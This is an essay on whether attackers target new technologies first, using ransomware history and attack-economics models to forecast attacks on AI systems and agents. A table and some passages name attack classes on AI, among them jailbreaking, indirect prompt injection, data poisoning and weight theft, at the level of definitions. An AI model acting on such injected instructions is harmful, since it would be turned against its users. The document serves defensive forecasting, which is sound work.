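# Why attackers target new technologies first, and what that predicts for AI

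## What the claim says and who the attackers are

People who work in computer security often say that attackers target new technology first. The usual reasoning is that makers rush new products to market, nobody yet knows well how they fail, and defences arrive later, so a new technology is for a while easier to break than an old one. By that reasoning, attackers should now be turning to artificial intelligence (AI). Companies are connecting AI models to their mail, code and customer records, and many run AI agents, which are models that act through tools, for example by browsing, running code or making payments. People who protect, insure or regulate these systems need some idea of which attacks will become common first, and the obvious place to look is the record of earlier technologies.

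Steve Winterfeld, a security adviser at Akamai, which carries and protects web traffic, gave a typical version of the claim in the TFiR interview *Why Agentic AI Is Already a Target for Cybercriminals*. He said criminals "change focus based on where our latest technology is", often because companies protect it less well, and because their future revenue comes from there. He has watched criminals move from websites to APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another, and expects them to target language models next and then AI agents.

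An older saying explains attackers' choice of target by money alone. The American bank robber Willie Sutton supposedly told a reporter that he robbed banks because that was where the money was, though he denied having said it. SecurityWeek's *Money is Everywhere, Should We Think More Like Banks?* applies the line to people who steal data and run email fraud. Where new technology carries money, Sutton's rule and Winterfeld's predict the same attacks. Their predictions differ for a new product that earns little, which is easy to break into but hardly worth it, and for an old payment system, which is well guarded but full of money.

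In *How Changing Technology Affects Security* (2012), the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued that attackers move quickly because they are free of procedure. A bank robber could use a motorcar for the getaway at once, while a police department had to decide that it needed a car, find the budget, choose a model and train its officers. This argument is mostly about criminals using new technology, and only partly about criminals attacking it. The Mafia did not move straight onto the internet, but new criminal groups did, and they were established within a decade or so of its commercialisation, which was faster than the police but slower than "first" suggests.

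### Probing, profit and the main target

The weakest version of the claim is that somebody starts probing a new technology almost as soon as it appears. One published demonstration is enough to make that true. A stronger version is that criminals make money from new technology early, choosing it over older targets. Showing this requires evidence of dated, repeated attacks for gain and a rough estimate of what the same people could have earned elsewhere. The strongest version is that new technology becomes the main target, with a larger share of attacks than older technology. Testing this requires a count that includes the older targets.

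Evidence that attackers probe a new technology early is therefore not evidence that it has become their main target, though people often cite it that way. When asked about attacks on AI agents, Winterfeld himself said, "I don't think it's common but it is definitely happening". His answer supports early probing and counts against the idea that most attacks already target agents, but it doesn't show whether attackers profit early.

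Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the broadest count of break-ins, does not settle the matter either. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, mostly from late 2024 to late 2025. Attackers got in through a software flaw in 31 percent of them, through phishing (deceptive messages) in 16 percent and through misused logins in 13 percent. The report counts a flaw in a brand-new AI product and a flaw in a ten-year-old mail server in the same category, so the 31 percent figure is compatible with any of the three meanings. For others to be able to check a claim about what attackers target "first", a forecaster also has to say how far an attack must have come, from demonstration to routine crime.

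### Who the attackers are

Cloudflare's *What is an attack surface?* compares the attack surface, meaning all the points where an outsider can try to get in, to the doors and windows of a house. A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit, which is the meaning shared by the many definitions in the *vulnerability* entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary. In the house, it might be a window latch that no longer catches. The exploit is the method that works on that weakness, such as sliding a ruler under the sash. The payoff is what the burglar gains from one success, and if it is jewellery, the burglar still needs to find a buyer.

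Now suppose the owner builds an extension and has not yet fitted a lock. Burglars can walk in, but they gain nothing until the owner moves the silver there, unless an inner door leads to the old house. New technology is often like that extension, with weak security and little worth stealing yet. An AI agent with access to a company's mail also has the equivalent of an inner door, because an attacker who gains control of the agent can use it to reach the mail.

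What counts as a payoff depends on who is trying the handle:

- Mass criminals want a little money from each of a great many victims, and they drop a target within days or weeks if it does not pay.
- Targeted criminals want a large sum from one chosen victim and will spend weeks or months preparing.
- States want information, and sometimes disruption or money, and can wait for years.
- Rival firms want a competitor's product or know-how for less than it would cost to develop, and their patience lasts as long as the competitor's lead is worth closing.
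- Hobbyists and researchers want standing, knowledge, a bounty or plain amusement, and may work at a puzzle for months with no prospect of income.

Sutton was partly a hobbyist. He wrote in his memoirs that he robbed banks because he loved it, and that the money was only like chips in a game.

Criminals choose between mass and targeted attacks partly by weighing the risk of getting caught. Every attack adds a little to that risk, according to the World Economic Forum's *A new threat to online security* (2014), so a criminal with a long view does better with fewer, richer victims, especially if he knows how rich they are. Ransomware gangs, who lock up a victim's files and demand payment, also choose their victims carefully. According to Dark Reading's *Using the Attack Cycle to Up Your Security Game*, they look for the worst-defended victims who are also the most likely to pay, because time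 spent on one victim can't be spent on another. The gang DarkSide studied its targets' finances and attacked one company during a week when the company was busy moving its files. Still, 69 percent of the ransomware victims in Verizon's data did not pay.

Outsiders were behind 88 percent of the breaches for which Verizon could identify a type of attacker. Most of these outsiders belonged to organised crime, which Verizon defines as any criminals with a systematic, repeatable process. State-affiliated attackers account for close to 15 percent. The motives of states and criminals overlap. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports from Verizon's 2025 edition that espionage was a motive in 74 percent of state-sponsored incidents and money in 28 percent. Two of the five types of attacker hardly appear in such data. Verizon excludes fraud against private individuals,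 which removes much of mass crime, and a rival who buys an account and copies a model's answers would probably never be recorded as a breach.

Researchers target new technologies because breaking something new earns them more recognition than repeating a familiar attack. Mass criminals have less reason to be early, since they would have to learn a system that has few users and no established way to turn access into cash. Researchers will therefore almost certainly probe any prominent new technology early, but the first published attack on it is weak evidence of when criminals will follow.

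### What there is to attack in an AI system

An online shop might offer its customers an AI assistant. The assistant runs on a model, a program that turns a customer's words into a reply. The model's behaviour is determined by its weights, the huge set of numbers that training produced, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most shops never hold the weights, because they rent the model over the internet from an AI company. They identify themselves with account keys, secret strings that work like passwords, and the company bills the shop for any use made with its keys.

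The shop's developers write a standing prompt with the rules the assistant should follow. The model reads this prompt along with the customer's question and any pages the assistant looks up. Tools let the assistant act, for example by finding an order or issuing a refund. Serving software passes requests between the customer, the model and the tools, and much of it is made up of packages, ready-made code that developers download from strangers. Some operators also keep training their model on records of its use, which gives outsiders a way to influence it.

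Nine classes of attack bear on these parts.

| Attack class | What the attacker does | Part of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen access | Uses someone else's keys or login to run models at their expense or read their data | Account keys |
| Jailbreaking | Words a request so that the model gives an answer its developer meant it to refuse | Model, through the prompt |
| Attacks on AI software | Exploits ordinary flaws in the programs that run or connect AI systems | Serving software |
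| Malicious packages and add-ons | Publishes harmful code, models or plug-ins for developers and users to install | Packages, tools |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, to make it act for the attacker | Prompt, tools |
| Distillation | Trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, here without its owner's permission | Model, through its answers |
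| Weight theft | Copies the weights themselves, by a break-in or with an insider's help | Weights |
| Data poisoning | Plants material in the training data so that the model later misbehaves | Training data |
| Adversarial examples | Alters an input, often imperceptibly, so that the model misreads it | Model, through its input |

Other catalogues divide the field differently. NIST (2025) arranges attacks in a hierarchy that includes the kind of machine learning, the attacker's goals and the stage at which the attack happens. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) object that this puts the same attack under several headings. *Securing AI Systems*, their guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, sorts attacks by technical method instead. It lists eleven types and puts jailbreaking and prompt injection under one name because they use the same mechanism.

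Jailbreaking and prompt injection are better forecast separately, because different people carry them out for different reasons. A jailbreaker is usually the model's own user and wants a forbidden answer. Someone who plants instructions in a web page is a stranger who wants to turn the assistant against its user. Distillation is not always an attack, since developers routinely train small models on the answers of their own larger ones. Kiribuchi and colleagues note that intent and permission distinguish an attack from this ordinary practice, so whether a given case counts as an attack can depend on the provider's terms of service.

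The guide also omits the theft of a model through an ordinary break-in, because it assumes that general security measures are already in place. That is reasonable for a guide to AI-specific attacks, but a forecast should include ordinary break-ins, since criminals have no reason to prefer attacks peculiar to AI. A product executive at Wallarm, which sells API security, argues in TechRadar's *Why decades-old attacks still work, and why that should worry you* that AI-specific attacks are a small part of what an AI deployment exposes. An attacker doesn't need prompt injection if the API in front of the model fails to check who may see which records. The executive adds that more than a fifth of organisations are still open to SQL injection (database commands slipped in through an input field) when first assessed, over twenty years after specialists began to study it.

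Stolen logins fit that argument. Sophos (2026), a security firm drawing on a customer base of over 625,000 organisations, finds that criminals now harvest logins connected to companies' AI services. Because this is an old method used on a new target, it supports the claim about new technology but not the idea that attackers rush to new techniques.

### AI as target and AI as tool

Writing about AI and crime mixes attacks on AI systems, where AI is the target, with attacks on anything else in which AI is the attacker's tool. Schneier's getaway car is an example of technology as a tool. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, a set of guidelines, treats securing AI systems separately from thwarting AI-enabled attacks.

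Trade coverage often does not distinguish attacks on AI from attacks that use it. Digitalisation World's *AI arms race*, a digest of the security firm CrowdStrike's 2026 threat report, mentions malicious prompts that attackers injected into AI tools at more than 90 organisations, and presents this as an example of adversaries using AI. The tools belonged to the victims, so the figure is about attacks on AI. ASIS International's *Attackers Increasingly Use AI To Target Trust, CrowdStrike Finds* reports CrowdStrike's better-known figure, an 89 percent rise during 2025 in attacks by adversaries who used AI. That figure does not show how often AI systems are attacked.

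The best evidence on how attackers use AI as a tool comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, matched the behaviour of malicious users to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and shared some of the results with Verizon. The data cover 793 attackers Anthropic acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. The median attacker sought help with about 15 techniques. For the median technique, 55 known malicious or offensive programs already performed it, and under 2.5 percent of the techniques observed were rare, with one such program or none. So these attackers mostly used AI to do familiar things faster. The sample includes only people whom one company caught, and Verizon warns that the findings may soon be out of date. AI tools affect attacks on AI systems indirectly. If AI makes attacks easier to develop,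 a target with few users becomes worth attacking sooner.

Many of the figures in circulation come from firms that sell defences. Akamai sells protection for websites and APIs, and its adviser sees criminals moving from websites to APIs. Wallarm sells API security, and its executive finds that AI's weak points are largely API problems. Both may well be right, but a firm sees best the attacks that its own products watch for, and it gains when customers worry. Some figures measure opinion rather than attacks, such as the 73 percent of survey respondents in Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) who say that AI-powered threats already affect their organisation significantly. Verizon's figures suffer less from these problems because they pool cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and insurance brokers, but they still include only crimes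 that somebody noticed and reported to a contributor.

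## Decide what counts as an attack having matured

Two people can agree on all the facts about attacks on AI agents and still disagree about whether those attacks have matured, because one looks for conference talks and the other for insurance claims. Forecasters can avoid this by sorting attack classes into stages of maturity and deciding beforehand what evidence puts a class in each stage.

| Stage | Evidence that is enough | Evidence that is not |
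|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | A paper, talk or working program that others can check | An argument that the attack ought to be possible |
| Seen in use | One confirmed victim outside a test | Blocked attempts and researchers' own trials |
| Repeated for gain | Several separate cases in which attackers got what they wanted | Demands and damage without a payoff |
| Traded | Tools or services on sale, with buyers | An advertisement that nobody answered |
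| Routine | Steady presence, year after year, in incident and loss statistics | One bad year |

The date of each stage is the date of the earliest evidence that passes its test. If the evidence shows only that a class of attack had already reached the stage, the entry should read "by 2012" rather than "2012". The stages usually come in this order, but criminals sometimes use an attack before any researcher describes it, and trade in an attack can start as soon as it makes money. Both happened with ransomware, which has a long enough record to show every stage.

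### Ransomware from 1989 to 2013

Between 8 and 12 December 1989, somebody in London posted thousands of floppy disks to computer users in Europe, Africa and Australia. Estimates in Virus Bulletin (1990), a journal about computer viruses, range from about 10,000 to nearly 20,000 disks. Each disk held a questionnaire about AIDS and a Trojan horse, a harmful program inside a useful-looking one. After about 90 restarts of the computer, the program scrambled the file names, hid the files and told the user to renew a software lease for $189 or $378, payable to a post-office box in Panama.

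The scheme soon failed. The program left the files' contents intact, and the analyst Jim Bates gave away software that restored their names. On 1 February 1990 the FBI arrested an American zoologist, Joseph Popp, on a British blackmail charge. Virus Bulletin reported his lawyer's statement that he "never made a penny out of this". That is only the defence's account, but saying the attack made money would require a recorded payment, so the disk counts only as seen in use.

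Its technical fault was that the program contained everything needed to undo the damage, so one competent analyst could free every victim. Young and Yung (1996), in *Cryptovirology*, removed this fault with public-key cryptography, in which a public key encrypts and a different, private key decrypts. Their virus carries only the public key. On each computer it generates a random session key, encrypts the files with it, then encrypts the session key with the public key. The victim sends the encrypted session key to the attacker, who alone can decrypt it and returns the original for a ransom. Taking the virus apart doesn't help victims recover their files, and one victim's session key can't decrypt another's files. Young and Yung built a working version for the Macintosh that was under 7 kilobytes long and finished its attack in 12 seconds.

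The method was now public and sound, but ransomware incidents remained few for more than a decade. Young and Yung recall in a 2017 column, also titled *Cryptovirology*, that some people told them no victim would ever pay. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Kharraz, Robertson and colleagues, 2015) dates criminals' file-encrypting Gpcode programs from 2004 to 2008 and reports that one version used an easily recoverable key. According to *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017), the criminal behind Gpcode failed many times before getting it right.

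Clear evidence of repeated gain comes from cruder programs in 2012. *Ransomware* (2012), a paper by O'Gorman and McDonald for the security firm Symantec, found that up to 2.9 percent of victims paid. One of the smaller gangs had infected 68,000 computers in a month and might have taken as much as $400,000. O'Gorman and McDonald estimated that the whole trade took over $5 million a year and thought the true figure was much higher. A larger gang used Reveton, one of a type of program that locked the screen and threatened the owner with a fine or arrest for an invented offence.

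Criminals were already buying and selling these programs by 2012. Some of the gangs in Symantec's study had bought their version rather than written it. Reveton was reportedly the first ransomware sold as a service, meaning that developers rent the program to other criminals, called affiliates, often for a share of the ransoms. Help Net Security's *Suspected head of Reveton, Ransom Cartel RaaS groups arrested* (2024) dates that to 2011 at the latest, while *Cryptographic ransomware encryption detection* (2023) gives 2012.

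CryptoLocker then combined the profitable business with the 1996 design. Its first samples date from 5 September 2013, according to Secureworks' *CryptoLocker Ransomware*. It encrypted victims' files with Microsoft's own well-tested routines and kept the unlocking key on the criminals' server. Most copies arrived through Gameover ZeuS, a network of infected computers built for bank fraud. Fox-IT's *CryptoLocker ransomware intelligence report* (2014) counted 545,146 infections by May 2014. About 1.3 percent of victims paid, for a total of around $3 million.

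### The missing cash-out route

For two decades, ransomware mainly lacked a safe way to collect payment. The 1989 disk relied on the post for payment. In Young and Yung's design, the virus displayed the attacker's telephone number so that the victim could call to settle the ransom, which few criminals would have wanted to try. Young and Yung also warned that a similar attack could take dollars directly "if electronic money is implemented".

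The screen-lockers of 2012 are the best evidence that payment was the obstacle. Victims could remove them with ordinary security software, so the cryptography was no better than in 1989, but the attackers still earned millions. By then a frightened victim could pay by buying a prepaid voucher, such as MoneyPak or Paysafecard, and handing over its code.

Cryptocurrency mattered less to ransomware in these early years than is often claimed. Kharraz and colleagues examined 1,359 samples from 2006 to 2014 and found that 88 percent used vouchers or similar prepaid money for payment, while only 28 samples used Bitcoin. Most of CryptoLocker's income also came through MoneyPak. Fox-IT valued the Bitcoin part at about $700,000.

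*Tracking Ransomware End-to-end* (Huang, Aliapoulios and colleagues, 2018) describes the limits of vouchers, though. Shops sold each kind only in certain countries, and the companies behind them had to obey local law, which might compel them to reverse or trace a payment. Criminals also had to resell the codes below face value. Bitcoin, which appeared in 2009, was on sale almost everywhere, and nobody could reverse a payment. Huang and colleagues traced more than $16 million from 19,750 likely victims over two years, and found that the operators preferred to cash out at one exchange, BTC-e. Bitcoin also made large ransoms practical. A Hollywood hospital paid $17,000 in bitcoin, which would have taken more than fifty vouchers at CryptoLocker's usual $300.

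Vouchers gave attackers a way to collect payment, and cryptocurrency let them do it on a worldwide scale. Other things changed in the same period. In 1995 the typical home computer was offline most of the time, and there were no big networks of infected machines to rent. The dates alone don't show how much each change mattered, but the success of the screen-lockers suggests that payment mattered more than cryptography.

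By 2017 ransomware was routine. Simoiu, Gates and colleagues surveyed 1,180 American adults for *I was told to buy a software or lose my computer* and estimated that it had hit 2 to 3 percent of them within a year. The trade in ransomware services also grew. *A Tale of Two Markets* (2022) reports that early operators were technically adept and charged fixed sums. By contrast, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023) that criminals no longer needed advanced skills. GandCrab was the biggest such service of 2018 and early 2019, and in *Different ways to cook a crab* (2019) Mundo Alguacil and Fokker could link individual samples of it to the affiliates using it. The LockBit service accounted for a quarter of ransomware attacks in 2023–24, according to the National Crime Agency's *Operation Cronos*.

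### Two lags

How quickly attackers came depends on whether we measure from the technology's public release or from the first demonstration of the attack. Either way, the measurement ends when the attack class reaches a named stage.

IBM released its personal computer in 1981. Somebody tried to extort money from PC owners eight years later, but on the 2012 evidence, criminals took up to 31 years to profit repeatedly, or up to 16 counting from Young and Yung's 1996 demonstration. CryptoLocker appeared only four years after Bitcoin. Criminals therefore look quick if we count from Bitcoin and slow if we count from 1996. But Bitcoin was their tool here, so those four years tell us little about how fast they attack a new target.

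The reverse can also happen. Suppose a researcher publishes a new kind of attack on ten-year-old office software in March, and gangs are making money from it by June. Attackers came early if we count from the demonstration, but not if we count from the software's release. For a forecast about AI, the lag from demonstration is usually more useful, because researchers have already published attacks of most kinds and the open question is how long criminals will take to make money from them.

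The starting event also needs a narrow definition. Histories of ransomware date its start to 1989, around 2005 or 2013, depending on whether the writer counts any extortion by software, only the modern run of programs, or only the file-encrypting kind that took off with CryptoLocker.

### Traps in the counts

A stage should be dated only by the event its test specifies, because the numbers of attempts, infections and payments can differ widely. Symantec caught the Reveton gang trying to infect 500,000 computers in 18 days, but that figure doesn't show how much the gang earned. CryptoLocker's 545,146 infections led to about 7,000 payments. Attackers' gains also need to be separated from victims' losses. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* gives the FBI's $1 billion for 2016 as profit in the main text, but a footnote describes it as the size the industry could reach, judging from early estimates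 of losses.

Detections of an attack rise when people start looking for it. Kharraz and colleagues saw new families of ransomware multiply between 2012 and 2014, but cautioned that their collection might lean towards recent samples, and that some programs alter themselves so often that one attack looks like many. Counts can also fall because the method of counting catches less. Secureworks ran servers that CryptoLocker's victims would contact by mistake, and logged 31,866 addresses over eleven days in the autumn of 2013 but 6,459 over eight days in December. Part of the drop was a real lull, but newer copies of the program also had fixed addresses built in, so fewer of them contacted the researchers' servers. Before reading a trend into a count, it helps to check when the counting began and whether the method stayed the same. This will matter for counts of hidden instructions on web pages,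 which few people looked for until recently.

Published cases undercount attacks by states because spies, unlike extortionists, try to keep their victims from finding out. WannaCry, which locked more than 200,000 computers in May 2017, used a flaw that the US National Security Agency had kept secret until outsiders exposed it. Anyone dating attacks on that flaw from public cases would have missed any earlier use by the agency. One example cannot show how often this happens, but such gaps make attacks look rarer and later than they were. Where states are the likely attackers, a lack of published cases is therefore missing data, and the first published case gives only the latest date by which attacks could have begun.

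Counts are misleading without a denominator. In its December 2013 data, Secureworks found 1,540 infected systems in the United States, 1,228 in Britain and 836 in Australia, which makes the United States look worst hit. Per million people, the rates are roughly 5, 19 and 36, which reverses the order. The rule is to divide the count by the number of people or systems exposed and compare the result with the same rate for an older target.

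Dividing a reported total by the ransom price can also show that the total is doubtful. The US Justice Department (2014) repeated an estimate that CryptoLocker took over $27 million in its first two months. At $300 each, 90,000 victims would have had to pay, which is nearly half of the roughly 200,000 computers the department said had been attacked by the following April. Fox-IT's payment rate of 1.3 percent is far easier to believe.

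### A form for any attack class

The form below is filled in for ransomware as an example. For a newer attack class, several lines will stay empty, and the first empty stage is usually the one to forecast.

| Line | What to enter | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| Class and target | A definition narrow enough that two people would count the same cases | Locking a personal computer or its files for ransom |
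| Release | When the target went on public sale or into public use | 1981 |
| Demonstrated | Earliest working version | 1989 in crude form, 1996 in sound form |
| Seen in use | First confirmed victim | By early 1990, after the December 1989 mailing |
| Repeated for gain | Earliest set of cases with a payoff | By 2012 |
| Traded | Earliest sale to other attackers | By 2012 |
| Routine | When it became a regular entry in statistics | By 2017 |
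| Lags to repeated gain | Years from release and years from demonstration | Up to 31 from release, up to 16 from the sound demonstration |
| Cash-out route | How access becomes money, and since when | Vouchers by 2012, then cryptocurrency |
| Who is counting | Since when, by what method, out of how many | Mostly security firms' samples before 2015, a population survey for 2016–17 |
| Weakest date | The entry that new evidence would most easily move | Repeated for gain, since screen-lockers were already about in 2008 |

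## Estimate when a new target starts to pay

Forecasters of a new class of attack often need to predict when it will reach the stage "repeated for gain". Criminals reach that stage only when the attack brings in more than it costs them. Economists and security researchers have studied the closely related question of why so many workable attacks never happen, and their answers give forecasters a rough way to estimate the date.

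### Attacks have to pay on average

Around 2010 close to two billion people used the internet, many of them careless about security, yet only a small fraction seemed to become victims in any year. Florêncio and Herley (2011) tried to explain this in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* They argued that anyone who attacks in bulk has to make a profit across everybody attacked, so occasional successes don't help if the failures cost more than the successes bring in. Knowing the name of somebody's dog may open a bank account here and there, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth, so nobody attacks that way on a large scale.

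Attacking a new target pays only when the average gain from an attack exceeds its average cost. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, averages the gain over every attempt, including failures, and his costs include finding suitable victims and turning access into money. He calls cost "the principal brake on attacker effort". He argues that if any attack were free, criminals would aim it at everyone all the time, and spam would drown out all other traffic.

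When a new target starts to pay depends largely on how the cost of an attack grows with the number of victims. In a scalable attack, such as spam or a virus, doubling the number of victims adds very little to the cost. In any other attack, each victim takes some work. Lecture slides on Herley's research, *Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (2010), compare the two using a real spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the spammer only broke even, each email cost less than a thousandth of a cent. For the same money, a criminal who spent an hour on each victim at the minimum wage would reach 386 people. Even if personalizing the emails made each one 4.5 times as productive, the personalization could cost no more than $0.00002 per email, which rules out any human labour.

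A criminal who works on victims one at a time therefore needs victims worth far more than the average, and must be able to recognise them. Such victims are rare. Herley notes in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that fewer than 2 percent of Americans have above-average wealth. Most kinds of attack take some work per victim, so they never reach most people. Scalable attacks reach nearly everyone, but they are hard to hide and quickly attract defenders and rival criminals.

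### Why scarcity protects a young technology

The density of viable targets is the fraction of a population that would yield a profit if attacked. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, shows how high this density must be for attacking everybody to pay. If a success brings a net gain of G and a failure loses the attempt's cost, C, the density must be greater than C / (G + C). If one person in a hundred is viable, the net gain from a success must be more than 99 times the cost of an attempt.

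Attackers can do better by choosing whom to attack. Herley describes an attacker who scores people on visible signs, such as address or occupation, attacks the best prospects first, and stops when the next person is no longer worth the cost. In his example, a success brings nine times the cost of an attempt, and the scoring ranks a viable person above a non-viable one 90 percent of the time. If 100,000 people in a population of a million are viable targets, the most profitable strategy catches about 82,000 of them. If only 10,000 are viable and everything else is the same, it catches 3,400.

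On these figures, a tenfold fall in the density of viable targets cuts the number of victims 24-fold and profit about thirtyfold. There are fewer people to catch, and each success has to cover the cost of more failures, so the attacker must stop earlier and give up on viable targets who don't stand out. The effect grows as targets become rarer. In another of Herley's cases, where the gain is 100 times the cost, going from one viable person in 100,000 to one in a million cuts the number of victims about a thousandfold.

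This protects young technologies, because they have few users and only some of those users are viable. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten has an AI agent, that an attack fools one agent in ten, and that the attacker can get money out in one case in five. Then one person in 500 is viable. If the attacker can't see who has an agent, attacking everybody is profitable only if the net profit from a success is more than 499 times the cost of a failed attempt. Someone who counted everyone with an agent as viable would overestimate the number of viable targets by a factor of 50.

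Attackers also lack experience with a new technology. They need many past victims to learn which signs identify a good one, and a new technology has none. Herley also shows how easily a newcomer runs out of money. If each attempt costs $20 and one in a thousand succeeds, an attacker with $10,000 has about a 60 percent chance of going broke before the first success, even if a success pays very well.

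Users of a young technology are also often spread across many products that work differently. When Herley splits one pool of viable targets into 20 separate pools, each needing its own attack, the number of victims falls by a factor of 17, although just as many people are vulnerable. This fragmentation protects users less if most products come to rely on one supplier or one common component, because a single attack then works on all of them. A forecaster should watch for that shared dependence as well as for growth in users.

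The density argument is weaker when an extra target costs the attacker almost nothing, as with spam. This matters for AI because instructions hidden on a web page work the same way. The attacker loses nothing if a thousand people read the page and only one uses an agent. In such cases, the fixed cost of developing the attack protects users, because the money from a handful of victims can't cover it. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) uses this to explain why attackers rarely bother with programs that have only a handful of users, though its subject is how language models may change that.

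### The Mac as a test case

The best-known attempt to calculate an entry threshold, the share of users at which a technology becomes worth attacking, concerns Apple's Mac computers, which had very little malware in 2008. In *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, O'Donnell (2008) attributed this to Apple's small market share and used game theory to predict when Macs would become worth attacking.

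Adam O'Donnell pictured a criminal choosing between writing malware for Windows and writing it for the Mac. He assumed that everyone on Windows runs antivirus software that stops 80 percent of new malware, that nobody on a Mac runs any, and that every infected computer is worth the same amount, v. Let f be the share of computers that are not Macs. An attack on Windows gets past the antivirus on a fifth of those machines and earns 0.2 × f × v. An attack on Macs gets through everywhere and earns (1 − f) × v. The criminal is indifferent when the two are equal:

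(1 − 0.8) × f = 1 − f

This gives 1.2f = 1, so f is five-sixths. Macs become the better target once they pass one-sixth of the market, or about 17 percent.

In April 2012 a Trojan called Flashback infected more than 600,000 Macs through a Java flaw that Apple had been slow to fix. Macs then had about 11 percent of the market. The *Forbes* reporter Andy Greenberg, in an article reproduced by MacSurfer, asked O'Donnell what had gone wrong. O'Donnell answered that antivirus software had become more effective than he had assumed, which made Windows less attractive and lowered the threshold. A laboratory test that March found that the weakest product caught 93.1 percent of samples and the best 99.7 percent. Greenberg put 93 percent into the equation and got a threshold of 6.5 percent.

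If antivirus software stops a fraction b of attacks on Windows, the threshold is (1 − b) / (2 − b). The table shows how the threshold changes with b.

| Attacks on Windows that antivirus stops | Mac share at which attackers are indifferent |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | 16.7 percent |
| 87.6 percent | 11 percent |
| 90 percent | 9.1 percent |
| 93 percent | 6.5 percent |
| 99.7 percent | 0.3 percent |

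The threshold is so sensitive because it depends on the share of attacks that get through. Stopping 93 percent of attacks instead of 80 cuts the number that get through from 20 in a hundred to 7. Going from 93.1 to 99.7 percent cuts it more than twentyfold. For an AI system with a filter against malicious instructions, the number to estimate is therefore the filter's failure rate. The arithmetic is easy to get wrong. Computerwoche reported in 2011 that O'Donnell put the threshold at about 6 percent when antivirus stops 90 percent of attacks, but his formula gives 9.1 percent.

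The other input, the Mac's share of computers, was nearly as uncertain. Securelist's *OS X Mass Exploitation* put it at just over 5 percent worldwide in 2011, and Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* at roughly 7 percent worldwide and more than 10 percent in the United States. TUAW's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (2011) cited counts of visits to popular websites that put it at 11.7 to 17.6 percent in the United States, Canada and parts of Europe. If the highest figure is right, Macs had passed even the original threshold a year before Flashback.

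The revised threshold of 6.5 percent is not a successful prediction, because Greenberg chose the input after the outbreak. By his account, Apple had passed 6.5 percent years earlier, so the revised threshold predicts the attacks too early, while the original predicted them too late. Together, the two thresholds only place the outbreak within a span of years.

Flashback also didn't clearly show that attacking Macs was profitable. Its owners used it to show victims their own advertisements and collect a fee for each click. Symantec found that in three weeks they displayed over 10 million advertisements, got about 400,000 clicks and earned $14,000, but apparently never collected the money because they couldn't complete the steps needed for payment. They had installed the advertising program on only about 10,000 of the infected Macs, so a better-run operation might have earned millions of dollars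 a year. By the tests for stages of maturity, Flashback was seen in use on a huge scale, but it doesn't meet the test for repeated gain.

An earlier case is better evidence that Mac users had become worth robbing. In spring 2011 criminals spread a fake antivirus program called MacDefender, and TUAW reports that they stole a number of users' credit card details. Researchers at Securelist, which belongs to the security firm Kaspersky, don't think it was a coincidence that this happened as Apple's market share passed 5 percent. They also point out that a 2007 project called the Month of Apple Bugs had already published many exploitable flaws in Macs. This supports O'Donnell's basic idea that criminals had stayed away more because there was little money in attacking Macs than because Macs were well engineered.

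Attackers probably don't all share a single threshold, though. Kaspersky's count of Apple malware, which Greenberg quotes, climbed steadily from almost none in 2003 to about 250 in April 2012. Criminals differ in their skills, costs and existing income, so some find a new target worthwhile well before others do. O'Donnell acknowledged that the model also leaves out the cost of learning to attack a new system. Antti Tikkanen of the security firm F-Secure told Scientific American that there was no real market for Mac malware or tools to write it, so attackers had to build their own. However, the first kit for Mac malware had gone on sale in 2011, and Rik Farrow wrote in ;login:'s *Musings* (2012) that two security contacts had told him of an active underground market.

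O'Donnell's model also assumes that every computer is worth the same to an attacker, so it doesn't cover spies. He told Greenberg that the computer controlling Iran's centrifuges is worth far more to an attacker than somebody's grandmother's PC. Farrow describes SabPub, a Mac Trojan that attackers emailed to chosen people to spy on them. Someone who wants one particular person's files doesn't care how many other people own the same kind of computer. Thresholds based on market share can help predict mass crime, but not when states will start to attack.

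### When security changes the share

O'Donnell took market share as given, but people may leave a system that is often attacked. *Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016) models users choosing between two platforms while attackers choose which one to target. Users gain from sharing a platform with many others, unless an attack succeeds. Attackers gain more from a platform with more users and weaker defences. In equilibrium, neither group has a reason to switch, and the ratio of the platforms' market shares equals the square root of the inverse ratio of their vulnerabilities. For example, a platform that is a quarter as vulnerable as its rival has twice as many users.

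Security then has a perverse effect. A safer platform wins users, and the extra users attract attackers, so attackers target it more.

The formula gives unrealistic numbers when checked against the market shares Daniel Arce quotes for 2016. Windows had about 91 percent of personal computers and the Mac 7.5 percent, a ratio of about 12 to 1. For the formula to hold, Windows would have had to be nearly 150 times less vulnerable than the Mac. People choose computers for many reasons besides security, such as price and the programs they need at work, so the model is more useful for showing the direction of an effect than its size.

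Arce (2026) also lets platforms choose how hard to defend themselves, in *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities*, presented at the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security (WEIS). Attackers still target a platform more as its market share grows, whatever its defences. Rival platforms also tend to raise their defences together.

His model also offers a reason why new technology tends to have weak security. Gaining users gives a platform more reason to watch for attacks only if a large enough fraction of attackers already targets it. That fraction is half the cost of monitoring divided by the value at stake. If monitoring costs a tenth of what a breach would cost, the threshold is 5 percent of attackers. Below that threshold, growth gives the owner no more reason to spend on defence. A young platform can therefore keep weak defences while criminals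 ignore it, and be badly prepared when they arrive. The 2026 paper doesn't test this theory against data or predict dates, but it suggests that forecasters shouldn't expect a product's security to improve just because it gains users.

### How theft changes over a product's life

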